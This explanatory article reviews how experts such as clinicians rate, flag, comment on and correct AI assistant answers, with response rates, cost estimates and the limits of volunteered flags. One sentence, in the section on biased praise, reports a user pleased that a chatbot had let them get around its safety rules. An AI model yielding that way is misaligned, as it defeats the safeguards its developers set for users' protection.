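# How domain experts give feedback on AI conversations, and how developers use it

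## What is expert feedback on AI conversations, and why not label everything?

Expert feedback on AI conversations is an assessment of an AI system's answers by people qualified in the relevant field, such as nurses, lawyers or teachers. Developers use it to find mistakes they could not recognise themselves and to decide what to change. For example, the engineers who build a hospital assistant rarely know whether a dose is right, and the clinicians who do know have limited time to check answers because they are treating patients.

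Suppose a nurse on a children's ward asks an AI assistant what dose of a painkiller a patient is due, and it answers 150 milligrams when the dose on the chart is 15. She notices the misplaced decimal point, gives the right dose and clicks a button beside the answer. Microsoft's *Share feedback on the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* describes such a button in a product already in use. The nurse must pick a verdict, such as "Looks good" or "Needs improvement". After a bad verdict, she can also choose a category and type a comment. A team reads the feedback later, and she gets no direct reply.

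That nurse is invented, but clinicians do report errors like hers. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments from physicians in a large US hospital system about AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. This shows that such errors happen, but not how often, because the figure counts only what physicians chose to write down. Nurses interviewed for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* also raised the problem. Among the 17 interviewed, those in neonatal intensive care were particularly worried about dosages and decimal points.

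A *conversation* is the whole exchange between a user and the system in one session. It consists of *turns*, each usually a message and the reply to it. The nurse may leave a *flag* (one click to mark that something is wrong), a *rating* on a fixed scale, a *comment* in her own words, or a *correction*, which is her edited version of the answer. To *label* an output is to attach any of these to it.

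The nurse sees the conversation, but the developer also needs the *trace*, the full record of how the system produced its answer, including the documents it retrieved and its calls to other programs. The 150 milligrams could have come from another patient's chart, a faulty dose calculator or a mistake by the language model itself, and each needs a different fix. One fix is to edit the *prompt*, here the written instructions the developer gives the model before the user's message. Another is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on chosen examples. A developer can also set up an *LLM judge*, a second language model instructed to rate the first one's outputs, ideally as the expert would.

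### Who gives the feedback

Paid annotators follow written instructions to label every item in a set of outputs that a developer has assembled, so the data has no gaps. Most annotators are not specialists, and hiring specialists is expensive. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of notes on therapy sessions, a single therapist's evaluation related to one note cost $190, and costs of this kind limited the dataset to 50 conversations.

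Ordinary users judge answers as they receive them, unpaid and only when they feel like it. They can easily spot some failures, such as a chatbot ignoring the question. But a patient who asks about a dose does not know the right one, and may well give a thumbs up to a confident wrong answer.

Domain experts are people qualified in the field the system serves, and some of them give feedback while using the system in their own work. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, an assistant at Stanford's hospitals that answers clinicians' questions from the patient's record. Each response has thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, and a thumbs down opens a text box for describing the error. A clinician using it knows the patient but has only a few seconds to give feedback. Her rating also mixes whether the answer was correct with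 whether it was suitable. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clinician may reject a correct answer because its style or content did not suit the situation.

Other experts review conversations on the developer's behalf, in time set aside for it. Vendors have built software for this; Databricks' *review queues*, for instance, give the reviewer a backlog of traces with set questions to answer. A reviewer can open the trace and compare many cases side by side, but she was not present during the conversation and may not know what the clinician at the bedside knew. Developers can combine such reviews with feedback from live use. For Hyperscribe, an AI scribe built into a medical record system, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) analysed 107 pieces of feedback from live use, and separately had twenty clinicians write scoring criteria for 823 recorded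 or synthetic cases (*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*).

Pay is therefore a poor way to tell these groups apart, since a hired therapist is both an annotator and an expert. The important differences are whether a person can see the mistake and how much of the surrounding situation they know. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advises against sending review to outside labellers because they lack the unspoken knowledge of the product and its users that instructions can't capture. It makes an exception for outside specialists brought in to act as a company's own experts. This advice is based on consulting experience, not a controlled comparison.

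### From labelled datasets to live conversations

The older practice was to label everything, which worked because researchers gathered a fixed set of inputs. People attached the right answer to each one, and researchers used the labelled set for training and testing. This method suits tasks with one right answer but is awkward for open-ended tasks, where many answers are acceptable and some are better than others.

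In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts to compare two short clips at a time and pick the better one, which is easier than giving a right answer. The clips showed a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. The idea that a few judgements might be enough for many cases is therefore older than today's chatbots.

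OpenAI then applied it to language models on a larger scale. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write model answers and rank the outputs of several models. They used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 requests, to train a second model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Its predictions then guided training on about 31,000 more requests that no human had labelled. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

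The same work showed that the public labelled datasets covered tasks that few of OpenAI's customers requested, though the labels themselves may have been good. Classification made up 3.5% of customers' requests and questions about a supplied text 2.6%, while 45.6% asked the model to write something. Models trained on two large public collections did slightly worse on these requests than a model trained only on the contractors' examples.

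Feedback from live conversations removes that mismatch but is less reliable. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website, where users could like or dislike each message and give a reason for a dislike. Users of its larger version liked 4% of turns and disliked about 3%. Crowdworkers who reviewed the same messages agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. A follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), used conversations from August to November 2022 for further training and released data for other researchers.

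The user of a hospital assistant such as ChatEHR is often also the expert, which partly solves the reliability problem. But a live system, unlike a dataset, keeps producing new conversations.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations in nine weeks. At that rate, an assistant with about 10,600 users would have 20,000 conversations a week. If an expert needs three minutes for each, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or a full working week for 25 experts. One expert who can spare two hours a week could read 40 conversations, which is 0.2% of the total.

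The three-minute figure is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. In *F-Actor* (2026), twelve computer scientists each rated 60 short dialogues for coherence and faithfulness to a given story. They took 56.1 minutes on average, or just under a minute per dialogue, and did not have to check any medical facts. The clinicians who worked on Hyperscribe spent a total of 919 hours, or about 18 minutes for each set of scoring criteria they completed. But that time covers much more than reading, since it includes training, studying the transcript and the patient's history, comparing several notes and writing the criteria.

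| Time per conversation | Hours to review 20,000 | Full-time experts (40-hour week) | Conversations read in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 seconds | about 310 | 8 | 128 (0.6%) |
| 3 minutes | 1,000 | 25 | 40 (0.2%) |
| 18 minutes | 6,000 | 150 | 6 or 7 (0.03%) |

Even the fastest rate would occupy eight specialists who did nothing else.

ChatEHR is smaller, but reviewing every session would still be expensive. In its first three months it handled over 2,800 sessions a week, which would take 140 hours to read at three minutes each. Shah, Ambers and colleagues value a physician's time at $120 an hour, so full review would cost $16,800 a week, while the language models behind the assistant cost about $1,500 a month. The researchers did not attempt full review, and even when they checked the assistant's summaries for claims that the patient's record did not support, they used a 10% sample of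 conversations. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the total had passed 150,000 sessions by July 2026, which would take 7,500 hours to read at the same pace.

Labeling everything has drawbacks besides cost. Someone who reads thousands of mostly acceptable answers stops reading closely. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who revised AI-written answers to patients' questions, warns that because most of the answers were good enough, clinicians are tempted to skip the detailed check. Reviewers also find out what they care about by looking at examples, as hamel.dev observes, so a team that labels everything against its first list of criteria may have to label it again.

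Reading more conversations also brings diminishing returns. The guide recommends starting with roughly 100 varied traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. After that, it suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle of two to four weeks. The expert with two hours a week reads 80 to 160 conversations in such a cycle, so one busy person can manage the recommended amount. The figure of 100 is a rule of thumb, though, and may not be enough for a given hospital or law firm.

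Forty conversations picked at random are too few to catch rare mistakes reliably. A failure that affects one conversation in 20 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among them, but a failure that affects one in 1,000 has only a 4% chance. At 20,000 conversations a week, that rarer failure still reaches 20 people, which is a lot if the mistake is a tenfold overdose. An expert's two hours are much more useful if something directs her to those 20 conversations.

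### The loop from a flag to a checked change

Comet's *Thread-Level Human-in-the-Loop Feedback for Agent Validation* starts from the observation that no expert has time to label every output. It proposes four steps: record whole sessions, have people annotate some of them, build an LLM judge from the annotations, and run the judge on the rest. Comet sells a platform for these steps, but its page gives no measurements of how well they work. The page also gives little guidance on which sessions experts should see, and it moves almost directly from annotation to building the judge, although many complaints need only a simple fix.

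A fuller version has five steps. The developer first collects feedback, then chooses which conversations an expert should read. Next, the developer interprets what the expert reports, mostly by working out what kind of failure occurred and where in the system it began. The developer then changes the prompt, the surrounding software, a judge or the model itself. Finally, the developer tests the change on *held-out* cases, which have expert judgements that the developer did not use in making the change.

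One complaint about Hyperscribe illustrates most of this. A clinician wrote that the note was nearly perfect, except that when the patient described her father's psychiatric problems, it recorded them as hers. The engineers traced the error to a prompt with vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family members, and switched to a speech-to-text model that was better at telling speakers apart. Shah, Hines and colleagues report that complaints of this type then fell markedly. There had been only eight such complaints, and the team made both changes at once, so nobody can say how much the new prompt contributed.

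Live complaints provide too little evidence for that kind of verdict, so the check needs its own set of cases. The Hyperscribe team compared seven versions of the system on its 823 cases. Rewriting a prompt around one complaint will usually fix that problem, but it may not fix similar ones, and it may break something that used to work. A developer who keeps adjusting the prompt while watching the score on the same cases will end up with a prompt tailored to those cases. A fair test for the nurse's decimal point would use dosing questions that the developer hadn't looked at while rewriting the prompt, with answers confirmed by a pharmacist.

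## How often do experts give feedback unasked, and what does it miss?

Experts who use an AI system in their own work typically rate fewer than one in a hundred of its answers. These ratings have helped developers find serious faults within hours, but they come from a small minority of users and tend to concern mistakes that are easy to see.

### Ratings from clinicians and programmers

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. According to Shah and colleagues, roughly 5% of users gave feedback. If that means 5% of the 1,075 people who had become routine users by December, it is about 54 people. The figure doesn't include how often each person gave feedback, so we can't tell what share of the assistant's 23,633 responses in those three months received any.

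Two-thirds of the feedback was positive. Among the five most common tasks, the positive share ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying what was keeping a patient from going home. Since all five were above the overall figure, the less common tasks must have averaged below two-thirds.

The researchers checked for unsupported claims without relying on users. They split each of the 719 summaries in their sample into short passages. For each passage, a program retrieved the most similar parts of the patient's record, and a language model decided whether the record supported the facts in the passage. The average summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims. Of these, 1.60 contradicted the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record had 3.5, and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none.

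These results are compatible with the thumbs up, because the two methods measure different things. A clinician may approve of a summary that saved her ten minutes even if one date in it is wrong. The automated check counts that date as an error whether or not it matters to the patient, and the model doing the checking makes mistakes too. The kinds of error also help explain the gap. Most of the errors the team read through from the pilot involved events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person or a misread plan of care. To catch these, a clinician has to go back to the chart, which the summary was supposed to spare her from doing.

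Shah and colleagues use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to estimate the error rate for each task. Because so few people respond, the share of thumbs down is safer to use for choosing which tasks to examine more closely, which they also recommend. In a later *Nature Medicine* article, *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, the team concluded that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) are not enough to monitor a system that clinicians can ask anything.

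A hospital in Brussels counted ratings per answer, which gives a clearer response rate. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that 28 senior physicians tried for a month. The physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of its answers. The researchers suspect the pilot rate was high because the participants were volunteers who knew they were being studied. A pilot may therefore overstate how much feedback a developer will get after launch.

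Griot and colleagues suggest several reasons why clinicians rarely rate answers. Rating competes with patient care, and skipping it has no consequences. Clinicians also have little reason to rate an answer that is merely good enough, and each further step, such as choosing a reason or typing a comment, discourages more of them. The researchers did not test these explanations, but physicians explained 13 of their 22 thumbs down and only 5 of their 25 thumbs up, which fits the suggestion that good-enough answers give them little reason to respond.

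One physician gave a thumbs up but complained that the assistant had not accurately transcribed a surgical protocol. A count of ratings alone would have recorded that answer as a success.

Programmers rarely volunteer feedback either. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of Google's coding assistant, professional developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), covering about 2% of conversations. The researchers then had a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message, treating messages such as "this doesn't work, fix it now" as feedback on the previous answer. This produced a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. When two of the researchers labelled samples of these messages by hand, they agreed with 85% of the model's negative labels and 69% of its positive ones.

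Tone can only be read if the user sends a follow-up message, and about 75% of sessions with the hospital tool ChatEHR consist of a single question and answer. Tone also reflects how the user feels about the answer rather than whether it is correct, so a programmer can sound pleased with subtly broken code.

### When the verdict is part of the job

ChatEHR also runs *automations*, fixed instructions that the system applies to many patients' records without anyone asking a question. One flags patients who might benefit from hospice care, and another flags surgical patients who might need a hospital physician to help manage their other conditions. A clinician has to decide what to do about each flagged patient anyway, so agreeing or disagreeing takes little extra effort.

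Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they judged and 77.9% of the surgical ones. These verdicts are more informative than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in a chat window, because the question is specific and the clinician has a reason to answer it. Shah and colleagues also add the verdicts to the cases they use to test each automation. The team could also track what happened to some patients. Of the confirmed hospice candidates, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care, and the surgical service saw half of its confirmed candidates.

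What an agreement rate means still depends on the automation's purpose. A third automation searches for infections after surgery and deliberately flags many possible cases, so its target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of them. A low rate is acceptable if the automation misses few infections.

The verdicts also cover only the patients the system picked out. According to Shah Lab, the hospice automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. If it misses an eligible patient among the other 560 or more, no clinician sees a suggestion to disagree with. To estimate how many it misses, someone would have to review a sample of the charts it rejected.

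Software can also require feedback. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the vendor required physicians to give feedback on AI summaries, and 147 of the 208 rated summaries came with free text. Compulsory feedback suits a short trial better than a busy ward, where physicians can quickly start dismissing the question.

### What hospital alerts taught

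Hospitals had collected feedback on software for years before they had chatbots. Their record systems show *alerts*, automatic warnings triggered by a patient's data, such as a low potassium level in someone taking the heart drug digoxin. Clinicians can usually *override* an alert (dismiss it without following its advice) and type a comment as they do.

These alerts follow fixed rules and do not converse. A broken rule makes the same mistake every time, so a handful of complaints can expose an error that affects thousands of patients. A language model's mistakes vary more from one conversation to the next, so the same number of complaints would probably reveal less.

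Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, gave clinicians two ways to comment on its alerts. They could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on the alert, which opened a browser window with room for a comment, or they could write in an override box in the alert itself. Alerts appeared 21.3 million times between January 2019 and June 2022. Clinicians clicked a face 6,028 times (0.03% of alerts) and wrote 393,444 override comments (1.8%), about 65 times as many.

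The hospital's alert team thinks the box did better because clinicians came to it while handling an alert, which they had to do before moving on. Choosing a reason for dismissing the alert also prompted them to explain. To use the faces, they had to stop and do something extra.

But many override comments were not feedback. Some gave a clinical reason for an exception, such as "Patient discharging today", and others accepted the alert. A few clinicians typed their passwords into the box by mistake. Others left messages for colleagues, such as that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan, but the system never sent those comments to the MRI staff. The faces produced far fewer responses, but more of them pointed to something that needed fixing, and any comment reached the team immediately instead of in the next day's email.

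About two-thirds of the ratings at Mass General Brigham had no comment. The team did not investigate these because it could not tell whether a frown rating was a complaint about one alert or general irritation with the record system.

A faulty drug alert showed the value of fast feedback. The alert was meant to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants that can interact dangerously with other drugs. Someone preparing a guide to the alert had changed its rule to fire for every adult, which made it easier to take a screenshot, and the changed rule accidentally went live. Negative ratings began to arrive within minutes of clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within 4 hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. A report through the ordinary help desk came much later than the first ratings.

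A single comment can be enough to reveal a less dramatic fault. A user at a small community hospital complained about an alert asking doctors to assign each patient to a primary team. When the alert team got in touch, it learned that this hospital did not use primary teams, so the alert was firing for every patient there. The hospital's leaders agreed to switch it off.

Comment boxes elsewhere have had mixed results. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of one alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, the alert fired 1,243 times and users left 98 comments, a rate of about 8%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users at two Saudi hospitals entered free text on less than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

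| System | What users could give | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, first three months | Thumbs up or down | About 5% of users |
| Brussels assistant, pilot | Thumbs up or down | 5.8% of answers |
| Brussels assistant, routine use | Thumbs up or down | Under 1% of answers |
| Google coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Mass General Brigham alerts | Faces | 0.03% of alerts |
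| Mass General Brigham alerts | Override comments | 1.8% of alerts |
| Kidney disease alert | Comments | About 8% of alerts |
| Saudi hospitals' drug alerts | Override comments | Under 0.5% of overrides |

### Finding the useful complaints

Hundreds of thousands of comments are too many to investigate one by one, so a team needs to know which are likely to reveal a fault. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether a comment's wording could help identify these. The idea came from a student at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham) who noticed that some override comments sounded remarkably angry.

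For each of the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, one researcher read up to 50 comments and compared the complaints with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings. They judged 62 rules to be broken and another 13 to need improvement. Together these were 62.5% of the rules they examined and 27% of all rules that fired during the study. The true share of all rules may be higher, since nobody checked those with fewer than ten comments.

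They then ranked the 120 rules in three ways and compared each ranking with those verdicts. The first used the number of comments per alert. The second used the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation from a hand-made list of signs of frustration. For the third, they labelled ten comments from each rule as worth investigating or not, and trained a simple statistical classifier to label the rest.

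| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 10 | In the top 20 | In the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| List of cranky words | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Trained classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Picking 20 rules at random would have turned up about 12 faulty ones, so ranking by comment frequency was worse than chance. One likely reason is that clinicians also use comments to justify sensible exceptions, so a sound rule with many exceptions collects many comments. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. The hospital eventually dropped the classifier. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so staff could read all of them each day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

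The comments also often helped explain the fault. One clinician objected to the digoxin alert because the patient's potassium was 4.3, well above the alert's threshold of 3.0. Aaron and colleagues found that the rule misfired when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was damaged) in place of a number. After the fix, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

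Anger about a chatbot may be harder to interpret, because it can be about an answer's tone or length as well as its accuracy. Developers can now use language models to summarize the comments. For *Why do users override alerts?*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used one to summarize 3,919 override comments on eight alerts. But a summary by either a person or a model still omits the views of experts who left no comment.

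### Why flags cannot measure a failure rate

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, and 10% contain a serious mistake. Experts flag 20% of the bad conversations and, by accident or out of disagreement, 1% of the good ones. The developer receives 290 flags: 200 on the 1,000 bad conversations and 90 on the 9,000 good ones.

The flag rate is therefore 2.9%, although the failure rate is 10%. Flagged conversations are a good place to look for mistakes, because 69% of them are bad, compared with 10% of all conversations. But 800 bad conversations remain unflagged.

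A developer might hope to work backwards from the flags to the failure rate. If *p* is the share of conversations that are bad, *a* the share of bad ones that experts flag and *b* the share of good ones that they flag, then:

flag rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The developer knows only the flag rate. Checking every flag also reveals how many were correct, but that still leaves three unknowns and two equations. Very different systems could produce exactly the same 200 correct flags and 90 mistaken ones:

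| Bad conversations | Share of bad ones flagged | Share of good ones flagged | Bad ones nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (4%) | 50% | 0.9% | 200 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 20% | 1% | 800 |
| 4,000 (40%) | 5% | 1.5% | 3,800 |

All the developer can conclude is that at least 200 conversations, or 2%, were bad.

Comparing flag rates over time does not solve the problem, because people's willingness to respond also changes. In the Brussels pilot, physicians gave a thumbs down to 22 of 815 answers, or 2.7%. In routine use, there were 100 thumbs down on roughly 20,000 answers, or 0.5%. The rate fell about fivefold mainly because far fewer people were rating anything. The negative share of the ratings rose slightly, from 47% to 53%, so the lower flag rate doesn't show that the assistant improved.

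Whether feedback is mostly positive or negative also depends on the setting. Two-thirds of ChatEHR's ratings were positive, while 59% of the faces that clinicians clicked on Mass General Brigham's alerts were frowns. Clinicians ask ChatEHR for help, whereas many alerts interrupt them, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap, whichever system was more accurate.

Flags also misrepresent which mistakes are common. Imagine that 200 of the 1,000 bad conversations have an obvious fault, such as an answer in the wrong language, and 800 have a subtle one, such as a plausible but incorrect dose. If experts flag 80% of the obvious faults and 5% of the subtle ones, the developer gets 160 correct flags for obvious faults and 40 for subtle ones. The obvious faults make up a fifth of the failures but four-fifths of the correct flags. The numbers are invented, but the complaints in Brussels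 did include obvious faults, such as an answer in Spanish and a three-minute wait with no answer.

Some mistakes go unreported because the expert never notices them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an assistant that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 patient records and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. The clinicians may have had reasons that the reviewers couldn't see, but it would be unsafe to treat their lack of feedback as approval. A more convenient feedback button would not have helped with mistakes the clinicians had accepted.

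Praise is also biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when ordinary chatbot users responded positively in their next message, their original requests were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than requests picked at random. In one example, a user was pleased that the model had let them get around its safety rules. Professional users have less reason to try this, but they may also praise an answer because it is convenient.

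Volunteered flags are therefore good for finding faults quickly, especially obvious ones that affect many people, as the misfiring drug alert did. But developers cannot use them to work out how often the system fails or whether it is improving. For that, they need experts to judge a random sample of conversations, including ones nobody complained about.

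## Should an expert give a flag, a rating, a comment or a correction?

When an expert sets aside time to review conversations, a pass or fail rating with a one-sentence comment usually gives the developer the most useful feedback for the effort it takes. A flag suits an expert who is busy with her own work, and a correction is worth collecting when the expert has to rewrite the answer anyway.

### One bad answer, four kinds of feedback

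Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman worried about constant nausea while taking a drug for acid reflux. An AI drafted a reply saying she might need to change her diet because of the medication. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

If a physician reviewing that draft for its developer only flags it, the developer knows that something is wrong, but not whether it is the length, the tone or the medical content. Mass General Brigham's alert team didn't investigate frowns that came without comments, for much the same reason.

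A rating of "fail" gives the developer no more explanation than a flag does. But a reviewer rates every conversation she reads, including the good ones, so the developer can work out how often the system fails. The developer can't work this out from flags alone.

A comment such as "Ask about pregnancy before advising on diet" takes a few seconds longer and identifies the mistake. A developer with no medical training can add it to the prompt or search for other drafts that should have asked a question first.

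A correction would replace the draft with "Is there any chance you could be pregnant?" The developer can use that as a model answer, but it doesn't include the reason for the change. Someone comparing the two texts might conclude that the physician just wanted a shorter reply.

| Form | Effort after reading | What the developer learns | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | One click | Something is wrong | Choosing conversations to review |
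| Rating | One click for every conversation read | How often the system fails | Measuring failure rates, testing an LLM judge |
| Comment | About a sentence | What is wrong, and often why | Naming failure categories, changing prompts, writing criteria |
| Correction | A few words to a full rewrite | What this expert would have written | Model answers, training examples |

A reviewer who is new to a case spends most of the time reading. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners compared pairs of AI-written hospital summaries and chose the one that the patient's notes supported better, or called it a tie. They made 90 comparisons in 30 hours, or one every 20 minutes, so typing a sentence as well would have added little time. A clinician who has just read an answer for her own work has already done the reading, so typing is most of the work of giving feedback.

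### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5

An expert giving a pass or fail rating makes a decision she already knows how to make, such as whether she would let a patient see the answer. On a five-point scale, she also has to distinguish a 3 from a 4, and another expert may distinguish them differently unless the developer describes each score in writing.

Averages can also hide serious failures. If one assistant gets nine 5s and a 1 for recommending a dangerous dose, and another gets six 5s and four 4s, both average 4.6.

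A finer scale is useful when most answers are acceptable and the developer wants to know which version is better. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft, or by telling a model how to revise the draft. Colleagues rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm. Answers that started as AI drafts scored better on all three. The raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction.

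Separate scales also show different kinds of weakness. One answer to a question about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery was "Follow your doctor's instructions carefully to ensure a safe and successful procedure." Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't answer the question, and the researchers give it as an example of low completeness. Rating an answer on three scales takes longer than giving one verdict, though, and an expert could have identified the same problem in a short comment.

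### A whole conversation, a turn or a passage

In a hypothetical conversation, a tenant tells an AI legal assistant that court papers about her eviction arrived twelve days ago. She asks what makes a landlord's notice valid, and the assistant explains it correctly. She asks how to complain about repairs her landlord never made, and it gives good advice. She asks for a letter to the landlord, and it writes a clear one.

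A lawyer who rated each reply separately might pass all three. But the tenant had 14 days to respond to the court, and the assistant never mentioned the deadline. She left with a well-written letter, unaware that she needed to file a defence within the next two days. The lawyer can see this failure only by judging the whole conversation against what the tenant needed.

A single "fail" on a long conversation doesn't show the developer where to look, so reviewers often note where it first went wrong. In this conversation, that was the first reply, which should have picked up on "twelve days ago". Later mistakes often follow from an early one, and fixing the early one may remove them all. Noting only the first mistake also saves the reviewer from describing every one that followed from it.

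The shortcut works less well when mistakes are independent. A hospital summary may contain a wrong date near the top and an unrelated wrong dose near the bottom. If a reviewer records only the date, the developer won't learn of the more dangerous error and will undercount dosing mistakes. Serious later errors therefore need their own note.

Marking a passage is even more precise, and the expert doesn't have to describe where the problem is. It works for a wrong dose, but there is no passage to mark when the assistant has left something out, like the tenant's deadline or the question about pregnancy.

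### Editing an answer or telling the model what to change

An expert who wants a better answer immediately can edit the text herself or reply with instructions. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. In its method, the expert corrects the mistaken passage and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there. Usually, the expert instead sends a message explaining the mistake, and the model writes a whole new answer. The model may fail to apply the feedback, damage parts that were already right, or fix the mistake but introduce new errors.

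The main experiments used no human experts. A language model that knew the right answers pointed out the earliest critical error in each response, and for in-place feedback it also made the edit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, two small models improved much more when the edit was made directly in their answers:

| Model | First answer | After replies with instructions | After edited answers sent as new messages | After in-place edits |
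|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

The figures are the share of questions solved by the final round, with a maximum of ten rounds. Most commercial providers don't let a developer make the model continue from edited text, but sending the edited answer as a new message gave most of the gain. On hard maths problems, however, this helped little or not at all. In one check on maths problems, only 40.6% of the edits made by the model playing the expert were appropriate, so a real expert might get better results. But larger models may follow written instructions more reliably than these small ones.

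Choi and colleagues also ran a study with 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English, published or not. In 90-minute sessions, participants improved AI summaries of papers they knew well. They tried three methods in varying order: replying with instructions, editing the summary directly, and a mixed mode that allowed both. They then rated each method from 1 to 10 on five measures, including satisfaction with the result and fatigue.

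Editing in place scored better than replying on all five measures, with the largest difference on fatigue. Participants who replied with instructions had to reread a new draft each time, and some found that the model had undone changes they had already accepted. The mixed mode scored best, and many participants used it to restructure the summary with instructions and then fix details by hand. Participants rated their own fatigue after a short session on one kind of task, so these scores are weak evidence of how tiring each method would be for a lawyer reviewing contracts all week.

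The eye surgeons in *Editing with AI* had a different experience. They rated giving instructions as less mentally and physically demanding than editing directly, partly because the model corrected grammar and fitted new points into the text. But when they changed an answer, instructing took 85 seconds on average, longer than the 52 seconds it took to write one from scratch. Direct editing took 50 seconds, although the study could not establish a statistical difference between the two editing methods on these answers. The surgeons needed 134 instructions to revise 51 answers, and the model sometimes deleted the wrong sentence.

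The device used may explain some of the disagreement. Three surgeons did a session on their phones, where moving a cursor is awkward, and all three preferred giving instructions. An interface that offers both instructions and direct editing would suit more people and give the developer more information, since an instruction is in effect a comment and a direct edit is a correction.

### Helping people explain what is wrong

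Even people who want to help often write comments such as "improve the flow". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users to find out why, and grouped the reasons into four barriers:

- The assistant loses track of the goal, which 10 of the 16 mentioned. Users then start again instead of explaining the problem.
- Checking whether the assistant has fixed a mistake takes too much work.
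- Users can tell that an answer is wrong but can't put the reason into words.
- Users give too little information, often just asking the assistant to try again.

All five inexperienced users in the group often gave up, because they didn't know they could correct the assistant at all.

The researchers then built a new interface. Users could highlight passages and attach comments, undo changes, compare versions side by side, or open a panel of model-generated questions meant to make vague feedback more specific. Twenty people did one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT.

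| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clear wording was not statistically significant. Participants still wrote comments like "Need one more version", even though they felt the interface had helped them express themselves. Nine of the 20 said the burden of giving the right feedback remained on them, and ratings of productivity and of the finished text barely changed. Sharma and colleagues tested all the features together, so it is unclear which ones helped. The participants were also general users working on their own texts, whereas a nurse with ten seconds to spare is unlikely to write 585 characters.

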